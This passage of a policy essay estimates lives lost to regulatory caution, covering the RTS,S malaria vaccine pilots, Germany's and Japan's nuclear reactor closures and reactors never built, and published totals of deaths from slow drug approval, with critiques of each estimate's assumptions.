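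The trial enrolled 15,459 children in seven African countries, some aged 6 to 12 weeks and others aged 5 to 17 months. Researchers randomly assigned a third of them to four doses of RTS,S, a third to three doses followed by a different vaccine, and a third to other vaccines only.

In the older group, four doses prevented 39% of malaria episodes and about 30% of severe cases over about four years. Three doses prevented 26% of episodes but no severe cases overall, because protection fell from 68% in the first six months after the third dose to zero after two and a half years. Children on three doses had less severe malaria than the control group for 18 months and more afterwards, probably because the vaccine had prevented some of the early infections that build natural immunity. The vaccine worked less well in the younger group at every stage.

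Three differences worried people. The meningitis and cerebral malaria counts below come from *Safety profile of the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine in infants and children* and cover only the older group, while the deaths cover both groups. About twice as many children received RTS,S as did not, so if the vaccine were harmless, the counts in the first column should be about twice those in the second.

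| | RTS,S | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 21 | 1 |
| Cerebral malaria | 43 | 10 |
| Deaths among girls | 123 of 5,091 (2.4%) | 33 of 2,603 (1.3%) |
| Deaths among boys | 95 of 5,215 (1.8%) | 55 of 2,550 (2.2%) |

WHO thought all three could be due to chance. The meningitis cases had several different causes and did not cluster after any dose. Vaccinated girls died at about the same rate as boys, but unusually few girls had died in the control group.

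Klein, Shann and colleagues disagreed in *RTS,S Malaria Vaccine and Increased Mortality in Girls* (2016). They calculated that a difference this large among girls would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand trials. But nobody had planned to compare the sexes, and searching through many subgroups will turn up some striking results by chance. They also had a precedent in a high-dose measles vaccine that health authorities withdrew after it doubled deaths among girls, but not boys, in the 1980s.

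The trial also gave no sign that RTS,S saved lives. Among boys and girls combined, 2.1% of the vaccinated children died, compared with 1.7% of the others. Few children died in any group, partly because trial doctors treated malaria promptly, so the trial was a poor test of whether the vaccine prevents deaths.

### Why the advisers asked for pilots

The European Medicines Agency reviewed the same data in July 2015 and concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. The agency wanted GSK to study the possible harms while countries began using the vaccine. Two WHO advisory committees, one on immunization and one on malaria, recommended pilots in three to five places before any wider use.

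Their main doubt was about delivery. Children needed a fourth dose 18 months after the third, at an age when few visit a clinic for vaccinations. The trial had found no overall reduction in severe malaria among children who did not receive that dose. In its announcement, WHO (2015) called delivery the "one primary question" and did not mention the safety signals. Its position paper three months later mentioned them and called for the pilots to measure deaths separately in boys and girls.

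The case for immediate use rested on four mathematical models, which predicted that vaccinating 100,000 children would prevent 200 to 700 deaths. WHO advised caution about these figures, because the models had not reproduced the late rise in severe malaria. Brian Greenwood and Ogobara Doumbo, who had worked on earlier trials of the vaccine, wrote that its effect on mortality was "not yet supported by empirical data". At $5 a dose, the vaccine would cost about $87 for each year of healthy life gained, compared with about $27 for bed nets.

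### How the pilots worked and what they found

Health ministries in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi ran the pilots. They divided the pilot regions into 158 areas with about 4,000 births a year each, and chose half at random to start vaccinating in 2019 while the rest waited (Asante, Mathanga and colleagues, 2024, *Feasibility, safety, and impact of the RTS,S/AS01E malaria vaccine*). Eighteen hospitals received equipment and training to tell meningitis from cerebral malaria, which requires testing fluid from the spine. About 26,000 local people reported the deaths of young children, and researchers visited the families to establish the cause.

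Two years of data, to April 2021, were enough to judge the safety signals. Meningitis admissions were no higher where children could get the vaccine, at 0.63 times the rate in comparison areas (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 1.79). The ratio for cerebral malaria was 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74). The vaccine's effect on deaths was almost identical in girls and boys. Only 60–70% of eligible children had received three doses, so any harm would have looked smaller in the data. After allowing for this, Asante and colleagues could still rule out effects as large as those in the trial for meningitis and girls' deaths, but not for cerebral malaria.

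Severe malaria admissions fell by 32% and deaths by 9%, though the confidence interval for the fall in deaths just reached zero. WHO had agreed beforehand that it could recommend the vaccine at this stage if the safety signals had not reappeared and the other results pointed to a benefit. It did so on 6 October 2021, without waiting for the full four years.

Victor Mwapasa and colleagues published the final results in May 2026, and Medical Brief's *Malaria mortality slashed in African children after vaccine* reproduces the counts. In the areas with the vaccine, 5,576 children of eligible age died, as did 7,534 who were too young or too old for it, a ratio of 0.74. In the comparison areas the counts were 6,152 and 7,044, a ratio of 0.87, so the ratio was 15% lower in the vaccine areas. Using the ineligible children corrects for areas that already had higher death rates or better reporting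 of deaths. The published estimate, which combines separate results for each country, is a 13% fall in deaths (3% to 23%). The reduction was the same for girls and boys, and Gavi's *Major study confirms impact of the malaria vaccine* reports that none of the safety signals had reappeared after nearly four years.

The advisers' main worry was partly right, since only about 40% of children got the fourth dose, but deaths fell anyway. GiveWell's *Malaria Vaccines* had suggested this might happen because the vaccine protects children when they are youngest and most likely to die of malaria, even if severe malaria rebounds later.

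### R21 and the rollout

A second vaccine, R21, followed much faster. It uses the same parasite protein with a different immune-boosting ingredient. Ghana and Nigeria licensed it in the spring of 2023. A Works in Progress article that year expected WHO to need several more years, but WHO recommended the vaccine that October. It did not ask for new pilots because it could rely on evidence from the first ones on a very similar product. The pilots therefore shortened the wait for R21, a benefit that critics of the delay usually leave out.

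The Serum Institute of India makes R21 in much larger quantities than GSK makes RTS,S, so supply no longer limits vaccination. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Expert comment* says that 25 countries now offer malaria vaccines and aim to reach more than 10 million children a year, which could prevent tens of thousands of deaths annually. Only five vaccinate nationwide. Kate O'Brien, WHO's head of immunization, says in CIDRAP's *RTS,S malaria vaccine averted 1 in 8 deaths among eligible kids* that demand is high and supply sufficient, but countries lack the money to buy enough doses. The Center for Global Development had earlier warned that doses might sit unused in warehouses unless donors spent up to $500 million on delivery.

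### What the wait cost

*Why Did It Take 35 Years for the World To Get a Malaria Vaccine?* (2022) cites a 2020 modelling study that estimated RTS,S could save 14,000 to 51,000 children a year, depending on how countries used it. At that rate, six years of use would prevent 84,000 to 306,000 deaths.

That estimate is too high for these six years, because GSK could not have made enough vaccine. After the 2021 recommendation, international agencies had 18 million doses to share out for 2023 to 2025, enough to give four doses each to 1.5 million children a year. The formula for deaths from delay should therefore use 1.5 million children instead of eligible patients multiplied by uptake. In the models, vaccinating 100,000 children prevents 200 to 700 deaths, which gives 3,000 to 10,500 deaths for each year of delay and 18,000 to 63,000 for all six.

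The pilots suggest a lower figure. They prevented 993 recorded deaths among 1.07 million children who had three doses, or about 93 per 100,000. At that rate, the six-year toll would be about 8,000. This is surely too low, because many of the children had been vaccinated only months before the count ended and some deaths went unrecorded. A fair range is 8,000 to 63,000. Earlier approval would not have made R21 available sooner, so the loss ends in 2024, when R21 became plentiful.

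The advisers caused only part of this. Preparation took 42 of the 72 months, data collection 24, and analysis and review about six. WHO chose the three countries only in April 2017, and their regulators authorised the vaccine in May 2018. Vaccination began in Malawi and Ghana in April 2019 and in Kenya that September. If preparation had taken one year, which is a guess at what was achievable, the whole wait would have been three and a half years. That is within the estimate in *Update on malaria vaccine and next steps*, in which Kallenberg and Furrer (2015) told the board of Gavi, the fund that buys vaccines for poor countries, to expect three to five years. Assuming one year of preparation, the request for pilots led to 5,000 to 37,000 of the deaths, and slow funding and organisation led to the remaining 3,000 to 26,000.

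The two causes are hard to separate completely. Gavi's board had said in 2013 that it would consider paying for a malaria vaccine once WHO recommended one. The advisers asked for pilots instead, which left the vaccine without its most likely buyer, and at the end of 2015 nobody had committed money to the pilots. GSK scientist Lode Schuerman told Works in Progress that the company then had to "put on hold the whole manufacturing side". This probably made the later shortage worse.

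All these figures assume that donors would have bought the vaccine with new money. If they had paid for it by spending less on bed nets, the earlier rollout would have saved far fewer lives, possibly none.

### Whether it was worth waiting

The advisers had to decide in 2015, when nobody knew that the signals would disappear. Suppose the excess deaths among girls had been real and as large as in the trial. Girls on the vaccine would then have had an extra 1.15 percentage points of risk, so vaccinating 100,000 children, half of them girls, would have killed about 575. If the vaccine was safe, it would have saved 200 to 700. Writing p for the probability that the harm was real, and leaving aside anything learned along the way, general use would have cost more lives than it saved if

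p × 575 > (1 − p) × lives saved per 100,000

If the vaccine would save 200 lives, waiting is better when p, the probability that it was killing girls, is above 26%. If it would save 700, the threshold is 55%. Few people would have put p that high on the basis of an unplanned comparison with a strangely healthy control group. Something like 5% to 20% seems reasonable, which favours vaccinating at once. But the trial had not shown that the vaccine reduced deaths, and doubt about the benefit lowers the threshold. The calculation also leaves out the risk that parents who learned a new vaccine was killing their daughters would have refused other childhood vaccines, which save many more lives.

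Wider use with ordinary safety monitoring would not have settled the question. Such monitoring depends on health workers noticing that a child falls ill soon after a dose, but the trial's excess cases were unrelated to the timing of doses. Many African children also die at home, where no health worker sees them. *Assessing safety in the RTS,S/AS01 malaria vaccine implementation programme* describes how the programme used strengthened routine reporting to look for rare, unexpected reactions, and hospital and community surveillance to test the signals from the trial. To compare girls with boys, the researchers needed data on 4,748 deaths among eligible children, about half of them in areas without the vaccine.

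A larger rollout in random order could have produced as much evidence, and sooner. GSK could supply vaccine for so few children that most districts would have had to wait anyway, and ministries in ten or fifteen countries could have drawn lots to decide which went first. The comparison areas in the actual pilots waited until 2022 or later, according to NEJM Clinician's *Malaria vaccination saves kids' lives*. Roughly a thousand children died in those areas whom the vaccine would have saved, far fewer than died because the vaccine was kept out of every other country. The larger rollout would have put more girls at risk, though. If 1.5 million children were vaccinated each year, a harm as large as the trial's would have killed about 8,600 girls for each full year's worth of children vaccinated before anyone detected it.

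## Nuclear power: plants delayed, cancelled and closed

Researchers could measure the malaria vaccine's effect because health ministries had drawn lots to decide which areas received it first. Nobody has assigned nuclear reactors by lot, so estimates of the lives lost when a country delays, cancels or closes them depend on an assumption about which other sources supplied the electricity.

Fossil fuel plants have usually made up most of the difference. They release fine particles, and gases that turn into fine particles in the air, while reactors release almost none. People who breathe the particles for years are more likely to die of heart disease, strokes and lung disease.

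### Deaths per unit of electricity

The estimates multiply two quantities:

deaths = electricity the reactors would have made × (deaths per unit from the replacement − deaths per unit from nuclear power)

The usual unit is the terawatt-hour (TWh), about what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* gives these rates, which cover air pollution and accidents, including those in mining and transport:

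| Source | Deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, Germany closed eight of its seventeen working reactors at once and two more by 2017, which removed an average of 53.2 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that hard coal plants made 28.5 TWh more as a result and gas plants 8.3 TWh more, while net imports rose by 10.2 TWh. Most of the remaining 6 TWh or so presumably came from brown coal, which causes about 33 deaths per TWh. The extra power from hard coal then caused about 700 deaths a year, brown coal 200 and gas 23. The reactors would have caused about two, so the net total is roughly 920 deaths a year before counting imports. Imports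 would add up to 250 if they all came from coal plants, and almost none if they came from French reactors.

The fossil fuel rates come from a 2007 study of European power plants, which have better filters than most. Our World in Data multiplied these rates by world electricity production and got 280,000 deaths a year. More recent research on air pollution implies 1.1 to 2.55 million. The worldwide rates could therefore be four to nine times higher, though Germany's may not be.

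The nuclear rate assumes 433 deaths from the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and 2,314 from Fukushima, nearly all caused by the evacuation. A United Nations committee could firmly attribute only 43 deaths to Chernobyl's radiation by 2006, but calculations that assume even tiny doses cause some cancers give totals as high as 60,000. Using 60,000 would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.6 deaths per TWh, still less than a quarter of the rate for gas.

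### Deaths that reactors have prevented

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, after subtracting 4,900 deaths caused by nuclear power itself. They assumed that coal would have replaced every reactor that ran at more than 65% of its capacity and that gas would have replaced the others, a mix of about 95% coal and 5% gas. Their coal death rate ranges from a quarter of the central figure to four times it, so the total could be anywhere from about 460,000 to more than 7 million.

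The assumption about coal matters even more than that range suggests. Kharecha and Hansen's figures imply about 66,000 TWh of nuclear electricity. If gas plants would otherwise have generated all of it, reactors prevented only about 180,000 deaths. Kharecha and Hansen reply that utilities built most reactors before 1990, when efficient gas plants did not yet exist. That is a good reason to assume coal rather than gas, but some countries, including France, built reactors largely to replace oil, which is somewhat less deadly than coal.

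Benjamin Sovacool and others criticised Kharecha and Hansen's paper for neglecting renewable energy. In their *Response to comment* (2013), Kharecha and Hansen deny that they treated nuclear power as the only major alternative to fossil fuels. The criticism has little force for the past, since renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2% of the world's electricity in 2000–2009. It has more force for their projection that nuclear power could prevent 420,000 to 7.04 million deaths by 2050, which assumes that only gas or coal would replace nuclear power. They call the results upper limits for that reason.

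### Closing working reactors

When a country closes a working reactor, researchers know how much electricity it had been making and can see which other plants ran more afterwards. Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly records of German power plants to predict how much each fossil fuel plant would run, given the weather, fuel prices and the demand left after wind and solar power. They then ran the model with and without the closed reactors' output.

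They estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 deaths a year, close to the 920 from the simple multiplication, and cost $12.2 billion a year, of which $8.7 billion was for the deaths. As a check, they estimated deaths again from air pollution monitors near the power plants. They describe the two results as consistent, but the cost of the deaths in the second was $4.3 billion a year, which implies only about 540 deaths. The second estimate should be lower, because it counted only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant, and fine particles travel much further.

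The published version, *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), lowered the estimated total cost to €3–8 billion a year. If fewer deaths explained the whole reduction, the toll would be between almost none and about 700 a year. But deaths still make up most of the lower cost, so at the bottom of that range something else must have changed. A lower money value for each death would also have reduced the cost, so 1,100 deaths a year may still be about right.

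Other totals for Germany differ mainly because they use different assumptions about what replaced the reactors. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out*, by the campaign group WePlanet, estimates 19,200 premature deaths from the loss of 800 TWh between 2011 and 2023, assuming coal replaced 98% of it. Jarvis and colleagues' figures imply that German coal replaced only about two-thirds of the lost output. That share would reduce WePlanet's total to about 13,000. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, puts the total at 5,800.

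In Japan, closing reactors killed people by raising electricity prices. All the country's reactors had stopped by May 2012, and power companies burned expensive imported fuel instead. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, compared regions where prices rose by different amounts. Between January 2011 and December 2014 they rose by 38% around Tokyo, which had relied on reactors for 28% of its electricity, and by 14% in Okinawa, which had no reactors. Households used less electricity one or two months after each increase, especially in winter, when most Japanese homes rely on it for heating. Cold weather then killed more people where prices had risen more.

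Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so they scaled the figure up to more than 4,500 nationwide. This assumes that people in small towns and the countryside reacted to higher prices as those in the largest cities did, though some northern households heat with kerosene. Oil was also expensive in those years, which is probably why electricity prices rose even in Okinawa. Some of the price increase, and some of the deaths, would have occurred even with the reactors running.

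They compared the 4,500 deaths from higher electricity prices with a projected 130 from Fukushima's radiation, a ratio of about 35 to one. An earlier version of the paper, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, included another 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, and the count that Our World in Data uses is higher still. Higher electricity prices probably caused more deaths than the accident and the evacuation combined, but the ratio is only about two to one on the Our World in Data count. Many of those who died in the evacuation were old people moved out of hospitals and care homes, so their deaths also resulted from caution.

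The Japanese estimate leaves out air pollution. Japan's reactors generated roughly 290 TWh in 2010. Replacing all of that with gas would cause about 800 deaths a year, and replacing it with oil about 5,200. Japan used mostly gas, along with oil and some coal, and people also used less electricity, so the pollution toll was probably between the two.

### Reactors that nobody built

In a few cases, a country finished a reactor and never switched it on. Austria completed one at Zwentendorf, but just over half of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum. The country later built a coal plant nearby. A reactor of Zwentendorf's size would make about 5 TWh a year, and using coal instead would cause about 120 deaths a year. The lost nuclear output was clearly due to the vote, because the plant was already finished.

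Most estimates concern reactors that never operated. In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) studied construction costs in seven countries that had built 58% of the world's reactors. He measured the learning rate, the percentage by which costs fall each time total capacity doubles. Costs fell quickly until about 1967 and then rose. In his summary, *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's*, he estimates that if the early learning rates and pace of building had continued until 2015, reactors would now cost about a tenth as much and the extra nuclear electricity would have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015.

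Lang's upper figure of 10 million prevented deaths requires a high death rate from coal as well as a lot of reactors. The world's coal plants generated very roughly 200,000 TWh over those years, so at 24.6 deaths per TWh, replacing all of them would have prevented about 5 million deaths. Reaching 10 million would take roughly twice that rate, which is possible if the newer research on air pollution is right.

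Lang's assumption about growth is much harder to defend. Almost every new technology grows fastest when it is small, and few keep up that pace for half a century. Some of the early fall in costs may also not have been real, because American manufacturers sold several reactors in the 1960s at fixed prices and lost money on them. Lang estimates what very cheap nuclear power would have been worth, but his data don't establish that it was achievable.

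Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft, found that the number of reactors grew much more slowly after the Chernobyl accident, especially in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel interests donated more after the accident, and their donations became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power in Congress. The abstract of an earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. It adds that countries kept older, less safe reactors running for longer as a result, so resistance to new plants may have increased the danger of an accident.

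Makarin and colleagues estimate that people worldwide lost 318 million years of life because of the slowdown. If each death from air pollution comes about ten years early, that is about 32 million deaths, around 17 times as many as Kharecha and Hansen estimate all the world's reactors prevented up to 2009. Such a large figure requires a far higher death rate than the ones above, and it should carry little weight until other researchers have checked it.

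American utilities stopped ordering reactors in 1978, eight years before the Chernobyl accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The number in operation kept rising through the 1980s only because builders were finishing old orders. Chernobyl therefore did not start the decline, although Tabarrok wrote in Marginal Revolution's *The Unseen Fallout* (2024) that it ended the construction of reactors in the United States. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) also treats the accident as just one of the industry's problems.

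### Why utilities stopped building

Safety rules raised costs because regulators tightened them repeatedly in the 1970s, while dozens of American reactors were under construction, and builders had to redo finished work. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 led to more changes. In Lang's data, costs start to rise for reactors begun in the late 1960s, before most of these rules existed, but companies were still building those reactors when the rules arrived.

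Regulation was only part of the cause. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision existed to satisfy regulators, and nobody has clearly separated its cost from the cost of poor management.

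Growth in American electricity use also slowed, from about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to less than half that rate afterwards. Utilities had ordered far more power plants than they needed, and they cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. No regulator was responsible for cancelling those reactors, although they would still have saved lives, because a finished reactor costs so little to run that it pushes coal plants out of use.

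High interest rates made every delay more expensive. Suppose a reactor needs $1 billion of work, spread evenly over the construction period. If construction takes six years at 5% interest, the reactor will have cost about $1.17 billion with interest by opening day. Doubling the construction time adds $0.2 billion, while raising the interest rate to 12% instead adds $0.3 billion. Doing both adds $1.07 billion, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The added cost can't be divided neatly between delay and interest rates, so people who blame regulators for the delay and people who blame the banks could each claim the whole amount and be partly right.

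Public opposition worked partly through regulation and partly outside it. Protesters could prolong construction through licensing hearings and lawsuits, and politicians could refuse to cooperate. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was ready to run, but New York State refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed in 1989 without operating commercially. Fear did not always match exposure to the danger. The Kennan Institute observes that countries nearer Chernobyl seem less affected by its memory, and Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from reactors.

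The last two reactors completed in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, were delayed for years after they were licensed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved the application in 2012 after a review of about four years. Construction of the two reactors finished in 2023 and 2024, about seven years later than planned, and the cost more than doubled to over $30 billion. The builders struggled with an unfinished design, faulty prefabricated parts and the bankruptcy of the main contractor. The length of the NRC's review doesn't explain the long construction, but the commission was responsible for some of the trouble, since a new rule on aircraft crashes had forced changes to the design.

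Working plants sometimes close for reasons other than regulation. Jeffrey Merrifield, a former NRC commissioner, told Congress that many American plants had closed because of cheap gas, subsidised renewable power or both (Merrifield 2020). By contrast, Germany's government closed reactors that could have stayed profitable, so the German deaths are among the few in the nuclear literature that clearly result from a policy decision.

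### Accidents, waste and weapons

The risk of accidents is the main argument for closing reactors early. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that the Fukushima accident will cost $330–750 billion over forty years. They valued the risk of accidents and the cost of storing waste at $3 per megawatt-hour, which put the benefit of closing Germany's reactors at $0.2 billion a year. At ten times that value, the benefit would be about $2 billion a year, less than the lowest published estimate of the cost of the closures.

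They also calculated how likely an accident would have to be to justify the closures. From 2011 to 2032, the closures would cost about $250 billion, a third of the highest estimate for Fukushima, so they would be justified only if they prevented a one-in-three chance of an accident that bad. The lower costs in the published version reduce this to between 10% and 25%. According to a study they cite, there is an even chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors, so its chance over the same period would be 1% or less. Someone could still favour closure, but only out of a very strong aversion to rare disasters, which average death counts don't fully capture.

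Waste adds little to the toll in these figures, though estimates of its harm depend on how much weight people give to effects thousands of years from now. Weapons are a more serious omission. The technology that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and India made its first nuclear explosive with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Kharecha and Hansen left this risk out because they thought nobody could quantify it meaningfully.

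Reactors prevented an estimated 76,000 deaths a year in 2000–2009. Civilian nuclear power would cancel that benefit if it raised the annual probability of a nuclear war that killed 100 million people by roughly 1 in 1,300. Few people would put the added risk from German or Japanese reactors nearly that high, since neither country is likely to build a bomb. The risk from spreading the technology to dozens of new countries is harder to judge.

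Growth in renewable power weakens the case against closing reactors only to the extent that the closures caused it. Germany's wind and solar output grew greatly after 2011, but if it would have grown anyway, the reactors could have run alongside it and replaced more coal. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed instead that the closures led Germany to add 30 TWh a year of renewable power, their estimate of the closures' cost fell only from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion a year, and their estimate of the deaths fell by about an eighth.

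### Faster licences and reopened plants

Governments have begun to reverse some of these decisions. In the United States, Congress told the NRC to speed up in the 2024 ADVANCE Act. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and applications to keep old ones running within a year, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds to the risk of cancer. Much of the cost of radiation protection depends on that assumption, which Kharecha and Hansen had also questioned.

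In 2025 the NRC also cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, to return to operation. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019 because it was losing money, plans to restart it and sell the power to Microsoft. Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law in May 2025, the same month Taiwan closed its last reactor. In January 2026 Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant. Germany closed its last three reactors in 2023 and has not reversed its phase-out.

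The lives saved by faster licensing depend on what the new reactors replace. A typical large reactor generates about 7.9 TWh a year. Opening it a year earlier prevents about 190 deaths if it replaces coal, 22 if it replaces gas and none if it replaces wind or solar power. Cutting a review from four years to 18 months would save about 55 lives per reactor if it replaces gas, as it would in much of the United States, and nearly 500 if it replaces coal. These estimates assume that construction starts and finishes earlier by the same amount, but Vogtle's builders fell seven years behind schedule after they had their licence.

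## Total death tolls and the errors in counting them

The tolls so far each cover one product, one law or one country's reactors, but several writers have tried to total the deaths from all slow drug approval. Their estimates range from about 2,000 Americans a year to 102 million people worldwide since 1962. The writers disagree mainly about what counts as delay.

### Gieringer's comparison of delay and accidents

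*The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) compared deaths from delay with the casualties of unsafe drugs. Dale Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford University, wanted to let people buy unapproved drugs that carried a warning. He agreed with Peltzman's conclusion but, like Senator Nelson, distrusted sales as a measure of a drug's worth.

To estimate deaths from delay, he listed diseases that new drugs had made less deadly between 1950 and 1977 and asked doctors and pharmacologists how much of each improvement the drugs had caused. He left out any improvement that had begun earlier. Tuberculosis deaths, for example, had been falling by about 4% a year since the early 1900s, so he credited drugs with only half of the later fall.

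Most of the gain came from drugs for high blood pressure, which prevent strokes. He could check the experts' guess for these drugs against surveys of patients. High blood pressure was involved in about 85% of strokes, and the drugs cut a patient's risk to a third or a quarter of what it had been, so treating every patient would have prevented about 60% of stroke deaths. Between 35% and 50% of patients got their blood pressure under control after 1950, so stroke deaths should have fallen by 21–30%, which is close to the experts' guess.

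He estimated that new drugs had cut the yearly death rate by a total of 50 to 102 per 100,000 Americans. In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 lives a year. If every drug had arrived a year later, that many more people would have died in total over the 27 years, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Excluding tuberculosis, for which doctors already had good drugs by 1947, the range is 32,000 to 65,000 per decade.

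Gieringer then multiplied by the FDA's average review time for important drugs, estimated in various reports at 8 to 19 months. He got 21,000 to 51,000 lives lost per decade for the shorter time and 51,000 to 120,000 for the longer one.

To estimate the harm that caution had prevented, Gieringer collected every drug accident worldwide between 1950 and 1980 that killed or disabled at least 100 people. Together they caused about 5,100 deaths and 18,000 disabling injuries. Thalidomide and two other disasters, all centred outside the United States, made up 85% of the total. One was an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler, which killed about 3,500 children in Britain, Australia and elsewhere. The other was clioquinol, a diarrhoea medicine that crippled or blinded thousands of people in Japan. If Americans had suffered accidents at the rate of other developed countries, another 1,000 would have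 died and 8,000 would have been disabled over the thirty years, or 3,000 casualties a decade. Gieringer rounded this up to 5,000, with 10,000 as a worst case, and concluded that delay had done far more harm than caution had prevented.

His estimate of lives lost to delay compares the United States with a country where patients wait for no review, while his accident figures compare it with countries that also reviewed drugs, but less strictly. Congress's auditors had found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months sooner. Counting only that extra time gives 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost per decade, so the mismatch hardly affects his conclusion.

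A more serious problem, which Gieringer admitted, is that most of the drugs behind his figures reached the market before 1962, when the FDA still reviewed drugs quickly. His total is therefore an estimate of the deaths that modern delays would cause if new drugs stayed as valuable as those of the 1950s, not a count of people who died. Marotta on Money nevertheless presents it as hundreds of thousands of lives lost to delay alone. Over the 23 years between the 1962 law and Gieringer's article, his rates give a total of 48,000 to 276,000 deaths.

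### The claim of 102 million deaths

Mike Sinn gives a much larger total in *The Continuous Evidence Generation Protocol*. He estimates that slow testing has contributed to 102 million deaths since 1962, with a range of 37 to 214 million. He published the figure online himself rather than in a journal. It depends on an average delay of 8.2 years between showing that a drug is safe and getting permission to sell it, which he calls the "efficacy lag".

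The figure probably comes from recent averages, because phase 2, phase 3 and FDA review together took 8.2 years in 2011–2020. Drugs waited less time in the 1960s, when the whole path from discovery to approval took an average of eight years, according to *Treatment Access, Health Economics, and the Wave of a Magic Wand*, an article on cancer drugs in Canada.

Only 1.3 of the 8.2 years is review, and counting that alone would cut the total to about 16 million. During the other 6.9 years, companies were testing whether their drugs worked, and most didn't. Phase 1 trials also can't show that a drug is safe, because so few people take part. The heart risk of Vioxx, for example, showed up in trials of thousands of people.

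Sinn's total also looks implausible when converted back into lives saved a year. Dividing 102 million by 8.2 years implies that the drugs approved since 1962 would together prevent about 12 million deaths a year, equal to a fifth of all deaths in the world, or roughly 150 per 100,000 people. Gieringer's highest estimate was 102 per 100,000, for a rich country where most patients could get the drugs. Later medicines, such as those for HIV, raise the true figure, but many people can't get them. Most Africans with HIV went without protease inhibitors for years after the FDA approved them, and faster FDA approval would not have made the drugs affordable.

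Sinn adds 416 million future deaths by assuming that every cure still to come will arrive 8.2 years late. But researchers learn from trials which ideas to pursue, so we can't assume that removing trials would bring the same cures sooner.

### Life-years lost to slow cancer drugs

Stewart, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *The importance of greater speed in drug development for advanced malignancies*, made a more careful estimate and stated its assumptions. They took 27 pairs of a drug and a cancer in which a trial had shown that the drug lengthened survival. For each pair, they multiplied the gain in median survival by the number of people who die of that cancer each year. Bevacizumab, which cuts off a tumour's blood supply, extended median survival in colorectal cancer by 0.39 years, and about 694,000 people die of that cancer annually. A one-year delay of the drug therefore lost about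 271,000 life-years.

The median for the 27 pairs was 79,920 life-years lost worldwide for each year of delay. Stewart and colleagues multiplied each figure by the time between the patent application, or the nearest date they could find, and FDA approval. The median time was 12 years, and the median loss was 1,020,900 life-years per drug.

They assumed that every dying patient would have taken the drug, which overstates the toll, and they acknowledge that many would not have. In Ontario, where the government pays, only 24% of patients with the most common form of lung cancer receive approved drugs once the cancer has spread. They also used median survival, which understates the benefit of a few drugs. Ipilimumab added less than four months to median survival in melanoma, but about a fifth of patients lived for years.

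Stewart and colleagues conclude that testing took most of the time, and they do not mainly blame the FDA. The agency approved 18 of the 27 uses a median of 1.1 years before the phase 3 results appeared in a journal, and the other nine a median of four months after.

### Which years count as delay

A three-year delay of the invented heart drug led to 15,000 deaths, or 5,000 a year. If the trial proving its benefit ended only one year before approval, a regulator acting on the evidence could have prevented only 5,000 of those deaths, because nobody knew in the first two years whether the drug worked. If doctors also had an older drug that gave half the benefit, the number falls to 2,500.

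As with misoprostol, slow uptake alone would not reduce it further. Suppose the drug reaches 10% of eligible patients in its first year on sale and gains 10 points a year until it levels off at 50%. Ignoring the older drug, these are the lives it saves with and without a one-year delay:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on time | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
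| Approved a year late | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Lives lost | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The loss is still 5,000, spread over five years. If use levelled off at 25%, it would be 2,500.

Gieringer noticed an exception. Doctors had drugs for high blood pressure in the 1950s, but by the early 1960s only about 12% of patients had the condition under control. The share reached 45% or more after a national education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the drugs a year earlier would not have brought that campaign forward. If the invented drug stayed at 10% until a campaign on a fixed date, a year's delay would cause 1,000 deaths instead of 5,000.

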